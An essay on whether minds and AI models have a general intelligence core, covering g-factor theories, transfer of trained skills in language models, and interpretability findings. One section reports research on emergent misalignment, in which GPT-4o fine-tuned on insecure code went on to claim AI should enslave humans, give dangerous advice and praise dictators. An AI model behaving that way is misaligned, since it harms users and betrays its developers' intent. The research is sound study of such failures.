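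Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, point out that factor analysis is mathematically guaranteed to yield a general factor whenever all the correlations between tests are positive. Finding one therefore adds less than it seems to, and the positive correlations still need explaining.

They also distinguish the statistical factor from an ability inside a person's head. Someone who is better than most people at vocabulary tests will probably be better than most at mentally rotating shapes, but they don't necessarily use the same ability for both. The factor describes differences between people, so if only one person were left alive, that person could still think but would have no *g*.

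Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare *g* with two other kinds of measurement. If many cheap thermometers agree on which places are warmest, the factor behind their readings is temperature, which causes them. An economic index also summarises many measurements, but it doesn't cause any of them. The statistics alone can't show which of the two *g* resembles.

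### Thomson's sampling theory

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that a general factor could appear without a general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 independent elements of equal importance, and each test draws at random on 70 of them. A person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 70. Any element used in one test has a 70% chance of being used in another, so two tests share 49 elements on average. Only the shared elements make the two scores rise and fall together, so the correlation is about:

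*r* = 49 / 70 = 0.7

With five such tests, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.7) / 5, or 76% of the variance, even though this imaginary mind has no core. For the component to account for 90%, as Krakauer found in AI models, the correlation would have to be 0.875, and each test would have to draw on 87 or 88 of the 100 elements. Much less overlap is enough to produce the human figures. If 12 tests each draw on only 40 elements, two tests share 16, the correlation is 0.4 and the first component accounts for 45%.

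Tests can also draw on different numbers of elements. *A gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) shows that if one test uses a share *p₁* of them and another uses *p₂*, the expected correlation is √(*p₁p₂*). Spearman relied on the fact that if a single factor explains all the correlations among four tests, then *r₁₃r₂₄* should equal *r₁₄r₂₃*. But on Thomson's account both products are √(*p₁p₂p₃p₄*), so the equality also holds for his imaginary mind. *Measuring mental capacity*, which compares the two accounts, concludes that they are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different things about how the brain works.

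Tredoux thinks that Thomson reintroduced general ability by assumption. He argues that each element is a small piece of general ability because it can contribute to any test, and that chance produces correlations only if tests can share these pieces. He is right that the elements have to be widely useful. But a hundred independent, equally important elements are not a compact core, so his objection supports the word "general" more than it supports the idea of a single core.

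His complaint about hard problems is more damaging. A problem with many steps, some of which depend on others, can't be solved just by applying more elements to it. Something also has to organise the work, and Thomson never explained what does.

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, who both defended *g*, had other objections to Thomson's theory. They argued that some very narrow tests are closely related to *g*, although the theory implies that such tests draw on few elements. Repeating digits forwards and backwards are similar tasks, yet they correlate only modestly. Brain damage can also impair one specific ability, while Thomson's theory seems to predict a general decline. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the evidence behind these objections is robust. The objections also apply mainly to the version of the theory in which tests draw on elements purely at random, and Thomson's idea doesn't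 depend on that.

### Mutualism

A general factor can also arise because abilities help each other grow. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) compares the mind to a lake. Lakes with clean water may also have more kinds of fish and plants, so measurements of lake quality could produce a general factor. The parts of an ecosystem support one another, which would explain the factor without any underlying "lake energy". Similarly, a child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies for thinking, and those strategies let the child use that memory more efficiently.

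In their model, each ability *i* grows towards its own limit *Kᵢ*, which depends on such things as the brain tissue behind it. The other abilities raise it further. Growth stops when:

*xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + *M* × (sum of the other abilities)

Here *xᵢ* is the final level of the ability and *M* is the strength of the help. The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, an average limit of 3 and an *M* of 0.05. The 16 limits were unrelated to one another. Without help the abilities would average 3, but with it they average 12 (3 + 0.05 × 15 × 12). The correlations between the abilities were close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted the results well.

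In the equation, a strength in one ability also raises the others. If a child's limit for memory is one unit higher, memory ends up 1.14 units higher and each of the other 15 abilities ends up 0.19 units higher. Two people could therefore do well on every test and have the same *g*, one mainly because of memory and the other mainly because of language.

Mutualism also accounts for some facts about development. A 1949 study found essentially no correlation between children's test results in their first three years and at 18. In the model, final levels don't depend on where a child starts, so early scores predict little. But the psychologist Gilles Gignac has objected that *g* is stable from the age of three, whereas under mutualism the correlations between abilities should grow throughout childhood. Van der Maas and Kan dispute his premises.

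The simulation shows that abilities strengthening one another would be enough to produce a general factor, but not that children's abilities strengthen one another this much. Something similar might happen during an AI model's pretraining, if learning grammar makes it easier to learn facts from text. The model's scores could then correlate because learning some skills had made it easier to learn others.

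### Process overlap theory

Kovacs and Conway kept Thomson's overlapping elements but said what some of them are. According to their process overlap theory, a test item requires both processes specific to its subject, such as handling words or shapes, and executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Many tests require executive processes, which is why their scores correlate. But no single process is necessary for every item, so in this theory there is no general ability.

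The theory also differs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. A weakness in one spatial process can be offset by strength in another, but strong spatial processes can't make up for weak executive ones. For an item that needs both kinds:

*P*(correct) = *P*(executive part) × *P*(spatial part)

Suppose a test item has a spatial part and an executive part, and a person must manage both to get it right. One person has a 60% chance of managing the spatial part and another has a 90% chance. If both have a 50% chance of managing the executive part, they will get 30% and 45% of such items right. If both have a 95% chance, they will get 57% and 86% right. With weak executive processes, the difference in their scores is only about half the difference in their spatial skill. This would explain why the general factor is stronger among people with lower scores, since they fail many different tests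 for the same reason.

The neuroscientist John Duncan and colleagues demonstrated an executive failure in experiments where people watched two streams of letters and digits on a screen and read aloud the letters from one of them. Near the end of each trial, a plus or minus sign indicated which stream to watch from then on. Some people regularly ignored the sign, although they could repeat the instruction correctly before and after the test. Almost everyone more than one standard deviation below average in fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) did this, but hardly anyone above average did.

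Making the task busier had no effect on these errors. People made more of them when they were given more complicated instructions beforehand, even when the extra instructions didn't change what they had to do at the time. People who had ignored the sign performed normally when the experimenters pointed out mistakes after each trial. This is a little like the car-wash question, in which some models recommended walking until a template made them write down the task, and failed again when the template was placed inside longer instructions. People can also lose track of a goal they understand, though the similarity doesn't show that the causes are the same.

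Kovacs and Conway also cite research on very simple tasks. Almost any such task correlates with IQ, but always at less than 0.30, so it accounts for less than 9% of the variance. The simple tasks don't correlate with one another, so they seem to capture several independent sources of *g*. Tests of working memory, in which people hold information in mind while using it, correlate with IQ at up to 0.80. According to process overlap theory, this is because they need many of the executive processes at once.

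The theory is weakest in its account of executive processes. Conway and colleagues admit that the original version treated these processes as a black box, and that researchers disagree about whether attention control is one ability or several. If it were one ability that limits performance on nearly every demanding task, process overlap theory would be hard to tell apart from a moderate version of the view that intelligence has a single core.

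### Evidence for a common cause

Defenders of a real general ability point out that *g* is consistent across tests and partly stable over a lifetime. Krakauer cites research in which entirely different sets of tests produced general factors that correlated at more than 0.95. The Psychologist reports that about half the variation in people's test performance is stable from age 11 to about 80, and that genes contribute substantially. Scores also predict how well people do at school and work.

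These findings show that *g* is worth measuring, but they don't show that it is one thing. Someone's general health can also be stable, partly inherited and useful for prediction, but nobody thinks a single organ is responsible. Thomson's theory also predicts the agreement between sets of tests, since two large sets would draw on nearly all the same elements.

Jensen suggested that *g* reflects the speed of mental operations, while Eysenck suggested that it reflects how efficiently nerves transmit signals. A common cause of this kind would affect every ability without being an ability itself, much as a faster processor speeds up every program on a computer. It would explain a general factor, but it wouldn't be the core that Byrnes or Yudkowsky had in mind, because running faster doesn't give a program new methods. The evidence for such a cause is limited so far. Kovacs and Conway call the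 condition of white matter, the wiring between brain regions, a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10% of the variance in *g*.

The best evidence for something like a core comes from brain scans and studies of brain damage. A set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes, which Duncan called the "multiple-demand network", becomes more active when people do harder versions of very different tasks, including arithmetic, remembering locations and resisting distraction. Nearby language regions respond much more selectively.

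In 2018 Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues examined 80 patients with damage to different parts of the brain. They used scans of healthy people to estimate how much of each patient's damage lay in the multiple-demand network and how much in the language system. Damage to the multiple-demand network, but not damage to the language system, predicted a loss of fluid intelligence. The reverse was true for verbal fluency, measured by how quickly people can come up with words.

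Damage to particular places in the brain is linked to a loss of problem-solving ability, which is stronger evidence than any correlation between test scores. We would also expect this if people had a core and a set of more specialised tools. But these places form a network spread over two lobes on both sides of the brain, and its many parts may do different jobs that hard problems usually need together. That would fit process overlap theory just as well. The network also doesn't contain everything that makes people capable, since a person with healthy frontal lobes still can't design a drug without knowing any chemistry.

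### Savants and selective deficits

Some people's abilities are as uneven as any chatbot's. Savants have a remarkable skill, often in music, drawing or calculation, and serious difficulties in other areas. Some can name the day of the week for dates many years away. In the 1990s the linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi Tsimpli described a man called Christopher, who could read, write and communicate in more than fifteen languages but couldn't look after himself and scored far below average on non-verbal intelligence tests.

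Savants show that a person can reach an exceptional level in one area without exceptional general ability. This matters more for interpreting AI models' successes than their failures. An olympiad medal by itself can't show that a model has a general ability, because an unusually good set of mathematical tools might be enough to win one. But savants don't show that people in general lack a core. Some savants may have a weak core and one extraordinary tool, and others may have a normal core that a disability prevents them from using in most situations.

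Brain damage can make an ordinary person's abilities uneven too. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported on three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by a stroke. The men could no longer use grammar to work out who had done what to whom in a sentence, but they could still do arithmetic, including subtraction, where the order of the numbers matters, and problems with brackets. Cases like these show that adults can reason about at least some things without working language. They count against the idea that language is the core of general intelligence, but not against the idea that something else is.

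Kovacs and Conway go further and conclude that there seems to be no place in the brain for general intelligence. Damage to one part of the brain can impair verbal abilities and spare spatial ones, while damage to another part can do the opposite. They argue that if people used the same single ability for vocabulary and mental rotation, an injury could not impair one without the other.

This argument counts against the view that a general ability alone determines performance on both tests, but hardly any defender of a core needs to claim that much. Suppose people use a core and a store of words on vocabulary tests, and the same core and a system for picturing shapes on rotation tests. Damage to the store of words would then impair only vocabulary performance, and damage to the picturing system would impair only rotation performance, while the core remained intact. Kovacs and Conway acknowledge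 that *g* theorists could reply this way, but consider the evidence from brain damage harder to dismiss than the rest.

Some patients lose fluid reasoning but keep much of the knowledge they had before their injury. That too is consistent with a core, if people need it more for solving new problems than for recalling old answers. A core would be much harder to reconcile with a patient who could still solve unfamiliar verbal problems but not unfamiliar spatial ones, despite seeing, remembering and picturing shapes normally. Such a case would suggest that reasoning itself has separate parts.

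Uneven abilities and a general factor are both consistent with a mind that has a general core and many specialized tools, and with a mind that has only the tools. Neither finding can therefore show whether there is a core. The same limit applies to AI models, whose scores correlate more strongly than people's but whose weaknesses look stranger to us.

### Evidence beyond test scores

Psychologists therefore also look at how abilities change. The Flynn effect, the long rise in IQ scores across generations, has been very uneven. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, where people choose the missing piece of a pattern, scores rose by as much as 15 IQ points per generation. On vocabulary and mental arithmetic, they rose by only two or three points in half a century. Kovacs and Conway take this as evidence against a single general ability, since an improvement in such an ability should have raised every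 score. But the coverage explanation could also apply here, because school and modern life may have given people much more practice with abstract patterns without changing any core they have.

Following the same children for years gives a more direct test of mutualism. If abilities help each other grow, children with unusually large vocabularies should later gain more in reasoning than others who started at the same reasoning level, and children with unusually strong reasoning should likewise gain more in vocabulary. If a single ability drives both, vocabulary should make no difference to later gains in reasoning once researchers control for that ability. However, an interested parent or a good school could also produce the pattern mutualism predicts by improving the two skills at different times.

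Experiments can separate abilities more cleanly. Psychologists can give people a second task that interferes with remembering words and see whether it interferes equally with remembering locations. They can also test one person on many days. If the person's scores on different tests rise and fall together, this suggests that something within the person affects them all, though it might only be tiredness. Even then, the result would concern how one mind works, unlike the usual comparison between people.

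Researchers can train copies of the same AI network on different material, and can disable chosen parts of it to see which abilities disappear. They can't do the equivalent with people, which would mean raising a thousand identical children on different lessons or permanently switching off a small part of a healthy brain.

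## How far a trained skill carries over to untrained tasks

The coverage explanation predicts that models will do worse in areas where they had little training, and that training in one area will help in others, because a general core would be used in all of them. The evidence is strong for the first prediction but mixed for the second, and much of the evidence for the second comes from small or outdated models.

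### Common and rare versions of the same task

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People have long used a shift of 13 to hide spoilers online, and it appears in internet text more than a hundred times as often as a shift of 12. Anyone who can decode one can decode the other, since only the number changes. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the same sentence in both ciphers. It correctly decoded the shift-13 version as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but decoded the shift-12 version as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

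McCoy and colleagues had predicted this sort of failure from the way developers train language models. A network that has spent most of its training predicting likely text should do better when the task is common and the right answer is likely text, even if probability has nothing to do with what the right answer is. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found clear effects of this kind. These are some of GPT-4's results:

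| Task | Common or likely version | Rare or unlikely version |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher (likely or unlikely message) | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words (likely or unlikely result) | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, a children's word game (common or rare rules) | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a message with a shift of 13 (likely or unlikely message) | 21% | 11% |

Arithmetic followed the same pattern. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When the researchers asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of the correct 490.2.

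A model will behave this way if it works out the answer unreliably and also favours familiar text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its decoding favours the correct message over a wrong one by 10 to 1, but the wrong message is 100 times as common in ordinary text. Multiplying these ratios gives odds of 10 to 1 for the wrong message. If more reliable decoding favours the correct message by 10,000 to 1, the odds become 100 to 1 for the correct message, and familiarity hardly affects the answer.

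Writing out the steps makes decoding a shift cipher more reliable. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested GPT-4 on all 25 possible shifts. It scored zero on most of them when it answered directly, but averaged 32% accuracy when prompted to reason in writing first.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in 2024, to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version. The model did about as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. For example, it was right 100% of the time when it formed acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9% of the time when it used the second letter, though it produced far more reasoning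 text for the second-letter acronyms.

The differences came back when the tasks got harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse alphabetical order. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

Even so, o1's improvement on the rare versions is some of the better evidence for transfer. OpenAI trained it to reason, and probably no one trained it specifically to make acronyms from second letters. But OpenAI hasn't published the training tasks, and o1 differed from the older models in other ways too. Making an acronym from second letters is also very similar to making one from first letters, so any transfer here is between closely related tasks.

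None of these tests controlled how often a task appeared in a model's training data. That is hard to do with natural text, because the same task can be worded in many ways. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem by adding artificial tasks, at chosen frequencies, to the pretraining text of OLMo, an open family of language models. One task was a comparison and the other was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. When the tasks were rare, larger networks still learned them but smaller networks did not.

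Whether training covers a task well enough depends partly on the size of the network, so a company that builds a larger model may close some gaps without adding any data for them. This fits the coverage explanation, but it also fits the many-tools picture, because a larger network has room for more tools. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether learning the comparison task made modular addition easier to learn.

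### Checkable answers and developers' priorities

Current models are much better at programming than at, for instance, designing an enjoyable literature course, and frequency in ordinary text doesn't explain the gap. Karpathy (2026), interviewed on stage at a Sequoia Capital conference that April (*Andrej Karpathy*), attributed the peaks in models' performance to two causes. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and developers build training tasks mainly for areas they care about, usually because those areas are valuable. He suspects that developers leave many checkable tasks out of training because there is little need for models to be good at them.

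Karpathy used chess as his example of developers' choices. He said GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5 because someone at OpenAI had decided to add a huge amount of chess data to the pretraining text. Many people had taken the better play as part of a general improvement. Karpathy said he had read about the added data on the internet, and he gave no figures. A summary of the interview, reposted by MarketNews, presents the extra data only as a possible reason.

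The chess example supports only half of his account. It illustrates how much the choice of data matters, but it isn't evidence that checkable answers matter, because pretraining on recorded games is imitation and doesn't require anyone to check who won. The same summary gives a rough formula in which the size of a peak is the product of verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. Chess doesn't fit this formula very well either, since a language model that plays chess has little economic value.

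Still, the general pattern is hard to dispute, though it might change if developers could check answers in every field. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* mentions rumours from 2025 that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" that could do this, but notes that nothing concrete had appeared. Karpathy thinks almost everything can eventually be made checkable to some extent, and suggests using a panel of language models to judge writing.

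His account is less convincing for the car-wash question, which he himself finds baffling. The answer is easy to check, so the lack of a check can't be why models got it wrong. The remaining explanation is that no developer had cared about such questions. That may well be true, but the same explanation could be given for any failure on a checkable task.

Karpathy's advice to companies implies that transfer is weak. He told them that models do very well on tasks close to those they were trained on with reinforcement learning and struggle elsewhere, in which case the company may have to do its own fine-tuning. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, who has taught machine learning to a wide audience, similarly explains that developers teach a model to use a web browser by building many simulated environments and training it repeatedly on a narrow set of tasks.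 Ng thinks language models are more general than earlier AI, which typically learned one task, such as predicting house prices. But he points out that a model trained on the entire public web still has trouble using simple websites reliably.

### A model trained only on the 15 puzzle

It's hard to know what a large model's training covered, so Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small model from scratch on a single puzzle. The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square, and the player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order. Bhatia wrote each puzzle and its solution as a string of symbols. The first 16 describe the starting board, each later one names the tile to move, and a full stop marks the end. He generated a million random boards, solved them all with a fixed method, and trained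 a network of the same type as ChatGPT's to predict the next symbol.

The network then solved 99.9% of new random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 test puzzles, it made exactly the moves the teaching method would have made. It can't have memorised the answers, because its training included only one in ten million of the puzzle's more than ten trillion possible arrangements.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. It made a few moves, then lost by trying to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

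Only about one in three million random boards is easy enough to solve in 20 moves or fewer, so a training set of a million boards would contain 0.33 of them on average. There is a 72% chance that it contained none (*e*^−0.33). The network was therefore good at the kind of board it had plenty of examples of but bad at the kind it had none of, which people would find much easier.

But the network did have practice with almost finished puzzles. Every solution in its training data passes through a board that is one move from solved, and the network made that last move correctly in nearly all of its 3,000 test games. Such a board had only appeared at the end of a long list of moves, never as a starting position. This suggests that the network hadn't learned to choose a move from the current board regardless of how the board came about. A person who could finish the puzzle after 80 moves could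 also finish it if they were handed the board with one move left.

The experiment shows that a network can perform almost perfectly on new problems that resemble the old ones without having learned the general solution. A high score on randomly chosen test questions is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than it seems. But the experiment doesn't show that all of a large model's abilities are this narrow. Bhatia's network was trained on only one game, with 17 symbols, so nobody would expect it to have a general core, and its training included nothing else that could have taught it what "solved" means.

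### Training on mathematics

To test how far a skill carries over, researchers can give a model that already has broad knowledge extra training in one subject, then test it on others. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, compared two methods of training open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on 47,000 mathematics problems. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, here taken from a larger model. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model has to find its own solutions.

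To see what changed, the researchers tested five skills: calculation (doing arithmetic or algebra), enumeration (listing every possible case), simulation (following a process step by step), fact retrieval (recalling a theorem or law), and what they call diagnostic checking (finding an error they planted in a solution).

Supervised fine-tuning gave jagged profiles. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the score for diagnostic checking rose to about three times what it had been before training, while enumeration and simulation fell below their starting levels. The 14-billion-parameter model got worse at calculation, simulation and especially fact retrieval, despite all its extra practice in mathematics. Reinforcement learning gave rounder profiles. (Jagged here means uneven compared with the original model, and people don't come into the comparison.)

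Both methods changed about 98% of the larger model's adjustable numbers, by similar total amounts. Bai and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from what each method trains a model to do. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to copy someone else's text word for word, including habits that don't matter. Reinforcement learning strengthens solutions the model already produces some of the time, so it should disturb the model's other behavior less. Consistent with this account, models that learned from long solutions, in which the teacher reasoned at length, performed more evenly across tasks than models that learned from short ones.

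This slightly complicates the coverage explanation. Both models practised on the same problems, but one became much more uneven than the other. The choice of subjects in training can't account for that difference, so the training method must matter too.

Part of the spike in diagnostic checking may come from the scoring. To get credit, a model had to give the right answer and visibly check itself, for instance by writing "wait" or "let's recheck". A model that had copied thousands of solutions containing such phrases would have an advantage even if it were no better at finding errors.

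A round profile also doesn't show that a skill has transferred, since reinforcement learning may have left the profile round simply by changing the model's behaviour less. Bai and colleagues tested the models on tasks that require little reasoning, such as writing a web page section that lists the features of a rewards programme. Training on mathematics helped little with these tasks under either method, though reinforcement learning mostly did less harm than the other method. The benefits were clearer in physics, which uses a lot of mathematics.

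Maggie Huan and colleagues, whose training recipe Bai and colleagues followed, had reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They looked at more than 20 open models with extra training in reasoning and found that most of those that improved at mathematics gained little in other fields.

Taken at face value, these results count against the coverage explanation. The earlier illustration gave wide transfer from mathematics a probability of 0.1 on the many-tools reading, 0.6 on the coverage explanation and 0.2 on the missing-core view. The probabilities of not finding it are then 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. Starting from one third each, the results are:

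- many-tools: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.43
- coverage explanation: 0.4 / 2.1 ≈ 0.19
- missing-core: 0.8 / 2.1 ≈ 0.38

These results support the many-tools reading and the missing-core view almost equally. Both predict that a model will do well where training was thorough and that little will carry over to distant tasks, so more results of this kind can't show which is right.

The results warrant some caution because the models were small and the training lasted for only one and a half passes through the problems. Mathematics may also be a poor choice of subject. If a model already has a general ability to reason, more training in mathematics might mainly improve its mathematics, just as a calculus course doesn't make a good lawyer better at law.

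### Narrow training with broad effects on behaviour

Some narrow training does change a model broadly. In 2025 Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the resulting model claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and praised dictators. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

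The effect depended on the apparent purpose of the code. In another version of the training data, the user asked for the same insecure code for a lesson on computer security, and the model trained on it didn't turn malicious. The fine-tuning seems to have taught the first model something like "behave as a malicious assistant would", as well as how to write insecure code.

This counts against the most extreme form of the many-tools picture, in which every ability is unrelated to the others. Something inside the model evidently affects its answers on many unrelated subjects. But the fine-tuning spread a way of behaving and didn't make the model more capable at anything. The model could presumably have written villainous text beforehand if asked to play a villain. Changing which of its existing abilities a model uses is probably much easier than giving it a new one, so broad changes in behaviour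 don't imply that skills will spread as easily.

### Reed's argument that models need practice

If skills carry over poorly to untrained tasks, that affects predictions about AI progress. Some researchers expect that once AI can do AI research by itself, it will soon build systems that are better than people at everything. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this won't happen quickly, because models become good at what they practise and AI companies have no practice material for most kinds of work.

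Reed points out that the internet is full of writing about negotiation but has hardly any step-by-step records of people negotiating. Programming is an exception because the code is itself the work. For most other jobs, training a language model is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed's own example is the board game Dominion, which Claude can write convincing advice about but isn't very good at playing.

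Reed then considers ways around this. A model might learn more from each example, but that doesn't help if there are no examples. The automated researchers might simulate the missing work, but they would have trouble telling whether success in a simulation meant success in the world. He cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Some information doesn't exist until customers react to a real product. An AI shut inside a data centre would therefore get better at its own tests and not at much else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Reed thinks companies will have to put AI to work across the economy and learn from the results.

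Reed's main evidence that transfer is weak comes from how companies spend their money. Mechanize, which sells purpose-built training environments, says an engineer spends a week building each one to correct a single failure in a leading model. Reed quotes the writer Zhengdong Wang, who says that each increase in scale used to bring many abilities at once, but companies now have to develop each one separately. Reed adds that if reinforcement learning generalised well, the companies would have shown it by now.

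Companies might pay for these environments even if skills carried over well, as with the spending on specialised training material that Epoch AI's writer discussed. Working through weaknesses one by one is also less hopeless than Reed implies. The largest of the skill catalogues that Morris and colleagues discuss has about 14,000 entries. If each took a week, one engineer would need about 270 years to work through them, so 270 engineers could finish in a year. A model can fail at a skill in many ways, and one environment won't fix them all. But companies this rich could afford many times that effort, especially if AI does some of the engineering. Reed's stronger point is that many skills can't be practised in a simulation at all.

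The most serious objection to Reed's argument is that people can learn a job while doing it, so an AI that learned as well as people do wouldn't need practice material in advance. Reed replies that nobody could develop such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on, and that evolution had such a range. Byrnes's point that a brain evolved for the savannah can also design rockets suggests otherwise. If the savannah's range of problems was wide enough, a large collection of games, proofs and programming projects might be too. Nobody knows whether it is, and the answer depends on whether a compact learning algorithm exists.

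Reed's conclusion would still hold even if Byrnes is right about the brain, as long as AI companies don't find that algorithm. The many-tools picture only has to be true of the models these companies are building, not of intelligence in general.

### Training on many tasks at once

According to Reed, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has replied several times that reinforcement learning may also start to generalise well as developers add more kinds of task. His analogy is with early language models, which didn't generalise well when trained on narrow collections of text but did when trained on a broad sample of the web. Reed considers the analogy weak, and so far the predicted improvement is mostly a hope.

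However, these experiments don't test the effect of training on many kinds of task. Bhatia trained on one puzzle, and Bai and colleagues trained on one subject. A model trained only on mathematics can earn its rewards with methods that work only for mathematics. If it has to solve thousands of different kinds of task, methods that work for many of them become more useful, because separate tricks for each would take up more of the network. Weak transfer after training on one subject therefore doesn't rule out strong transfer after training on many. An experiment could test this by training copies of a model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, with the same total amount of practice, and comparing them on kinds that none of them had seen.

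When OpenAI announced in July 2025 that a model had reached gold-medal level on the mathematics olympiad, its researcher Alexander Wei wrote that the company had used general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing power when answering, not a method designed for the contest. But a general-purpose method can still rely on a lot of mathematical training material, and OpenAI didn't publish what it used. Google was more open about Gemini Deep Think. It gave the model a curated set of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on how to approach olympiad questions.

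These claims suggest that developers didn't need an architecture specific to mathematics, which supports Yudkowsky's expectation about simple designs. But they don't show how well the models would have done at the olympiad with little mathematics in their training, or how much training on mathematics helped with other tasks.

Defenders of the coverage explanation can also point to models that learn more from less data. Reed doubts that this has happened on a large scale, and cites two writers who attribute most of the efficiency gains to better data rather than better learning methods. The OLMo experiment is a small piece of evidence against him, since the larger networks learned tasks from fewer examples than the smaller ones needed. But even the largest models are trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

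### Whether people generalise better

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and now the head of Safe Superintelligence, said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he considers it obvious that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He thinks this is the most fundamental problem with them. He compared two imaginary students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, only more so.

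A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours partly because people have evolved good vision and control of movement. Sutskever accepted this explanation for driving, but not for mathematics or programming, which are much too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concluded that people probably just have a better way of learning than AI models do.

That conclusion resembles the missing-core view. Ng makes almost the same observation, that people generalise to a far wider range of tasks after much less reading and practice, but explains it differently. He suggests that people may benefit from learning continuously from feedback, better ways of representing what they see, and many other mechanisms that nobody yet understands. This would fit the many-tools picture equally well. Even if both men are right about the gap between models and people, it still wouldn't be clear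 whether the gap has one cause or many.

Practising one skill does surprisingly little for people's other skills. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people to estimate the areas of some shapes and found only limited improvement with other shapes. More recently, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of chess lessons, music lessons and memory training. The best-controlled studies found little or no effect on skills very different from those trained. A chess master is not noticeably better than other people at planning a business. People might look almost as narrow as AI models if researchers gave them the same test that Bai and colleagues gave the models.

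People are much better than models at learning new tasks. A new employee can usually learn an unfamiliar program in a few days from a handful of examples and occasional corrections, without first practicing in a simulated office. To test the ability Sutskever and Byrnes have in mind, it would be better to give people and models the same short introduction to an invented task and measure how quickly each improves than to test whether learning mathematics helps with writing.

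## What has been found inside the models

Researchers with access to a network's weights can follow every calculation it makes, switch off any part and ask the same question again. If a model has a core, some of its components should be used in many unrelated tasks, and switching them off should worsen performance on all of those tasks. If it has only a stock of tools, it should have separable parts, and switching one off should worsen performance on one family of tasks without affecting the rest.

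A part of a model that is used in many tasks isn't necessarily a core. Every task a language model does begins with reading text, so damage to the parts that recognise words would harm its performance on all of them. A core would also have to do some of the problem-solving, such as combining facts or choosing the next step. As with people, finding specialised parts in a model doesn't rule out a core.

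### Reading and switching off parts of a network

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token of text. Each layer of the network reads these lists and adds to them, and the model uses the last layer's result to predict the next token. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and units called neurons respond to particular patterns in a list. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features, which are patterns of activity that each match one recognisable idea, such as Texas or a rhyme. A circuit is a set of components that carry out a task together.

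A feature can be active without affecting the answer, so researchers test its role by interfering with it. In ablation, they set a component's activity to zero or to its average value. In patching, they replace that activity with the same component's activity from a different question. Suppose a model is working out 226 − 68 and researchers replace one layer's activity with its activity from 21 + 17. If 38 becomes more likely and 158 less likely, that layer carries information the model uses for its answer.

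### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used these methods to study how language models do arithmetic without writing out any working. They examined four open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and report mainly on Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion.

Patching one component of a language model at a time showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation sign to the last position in an arithmetic question, where the later layers work out the answer. With only this circuit running and everything else set to its average activity, the model retained 96% of its performance.

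The researchers then patched single neurons. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to get the sums right. To see what these neurons do, the researchers plotted each one's activity across pairs of numbers. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers is within a certain range.

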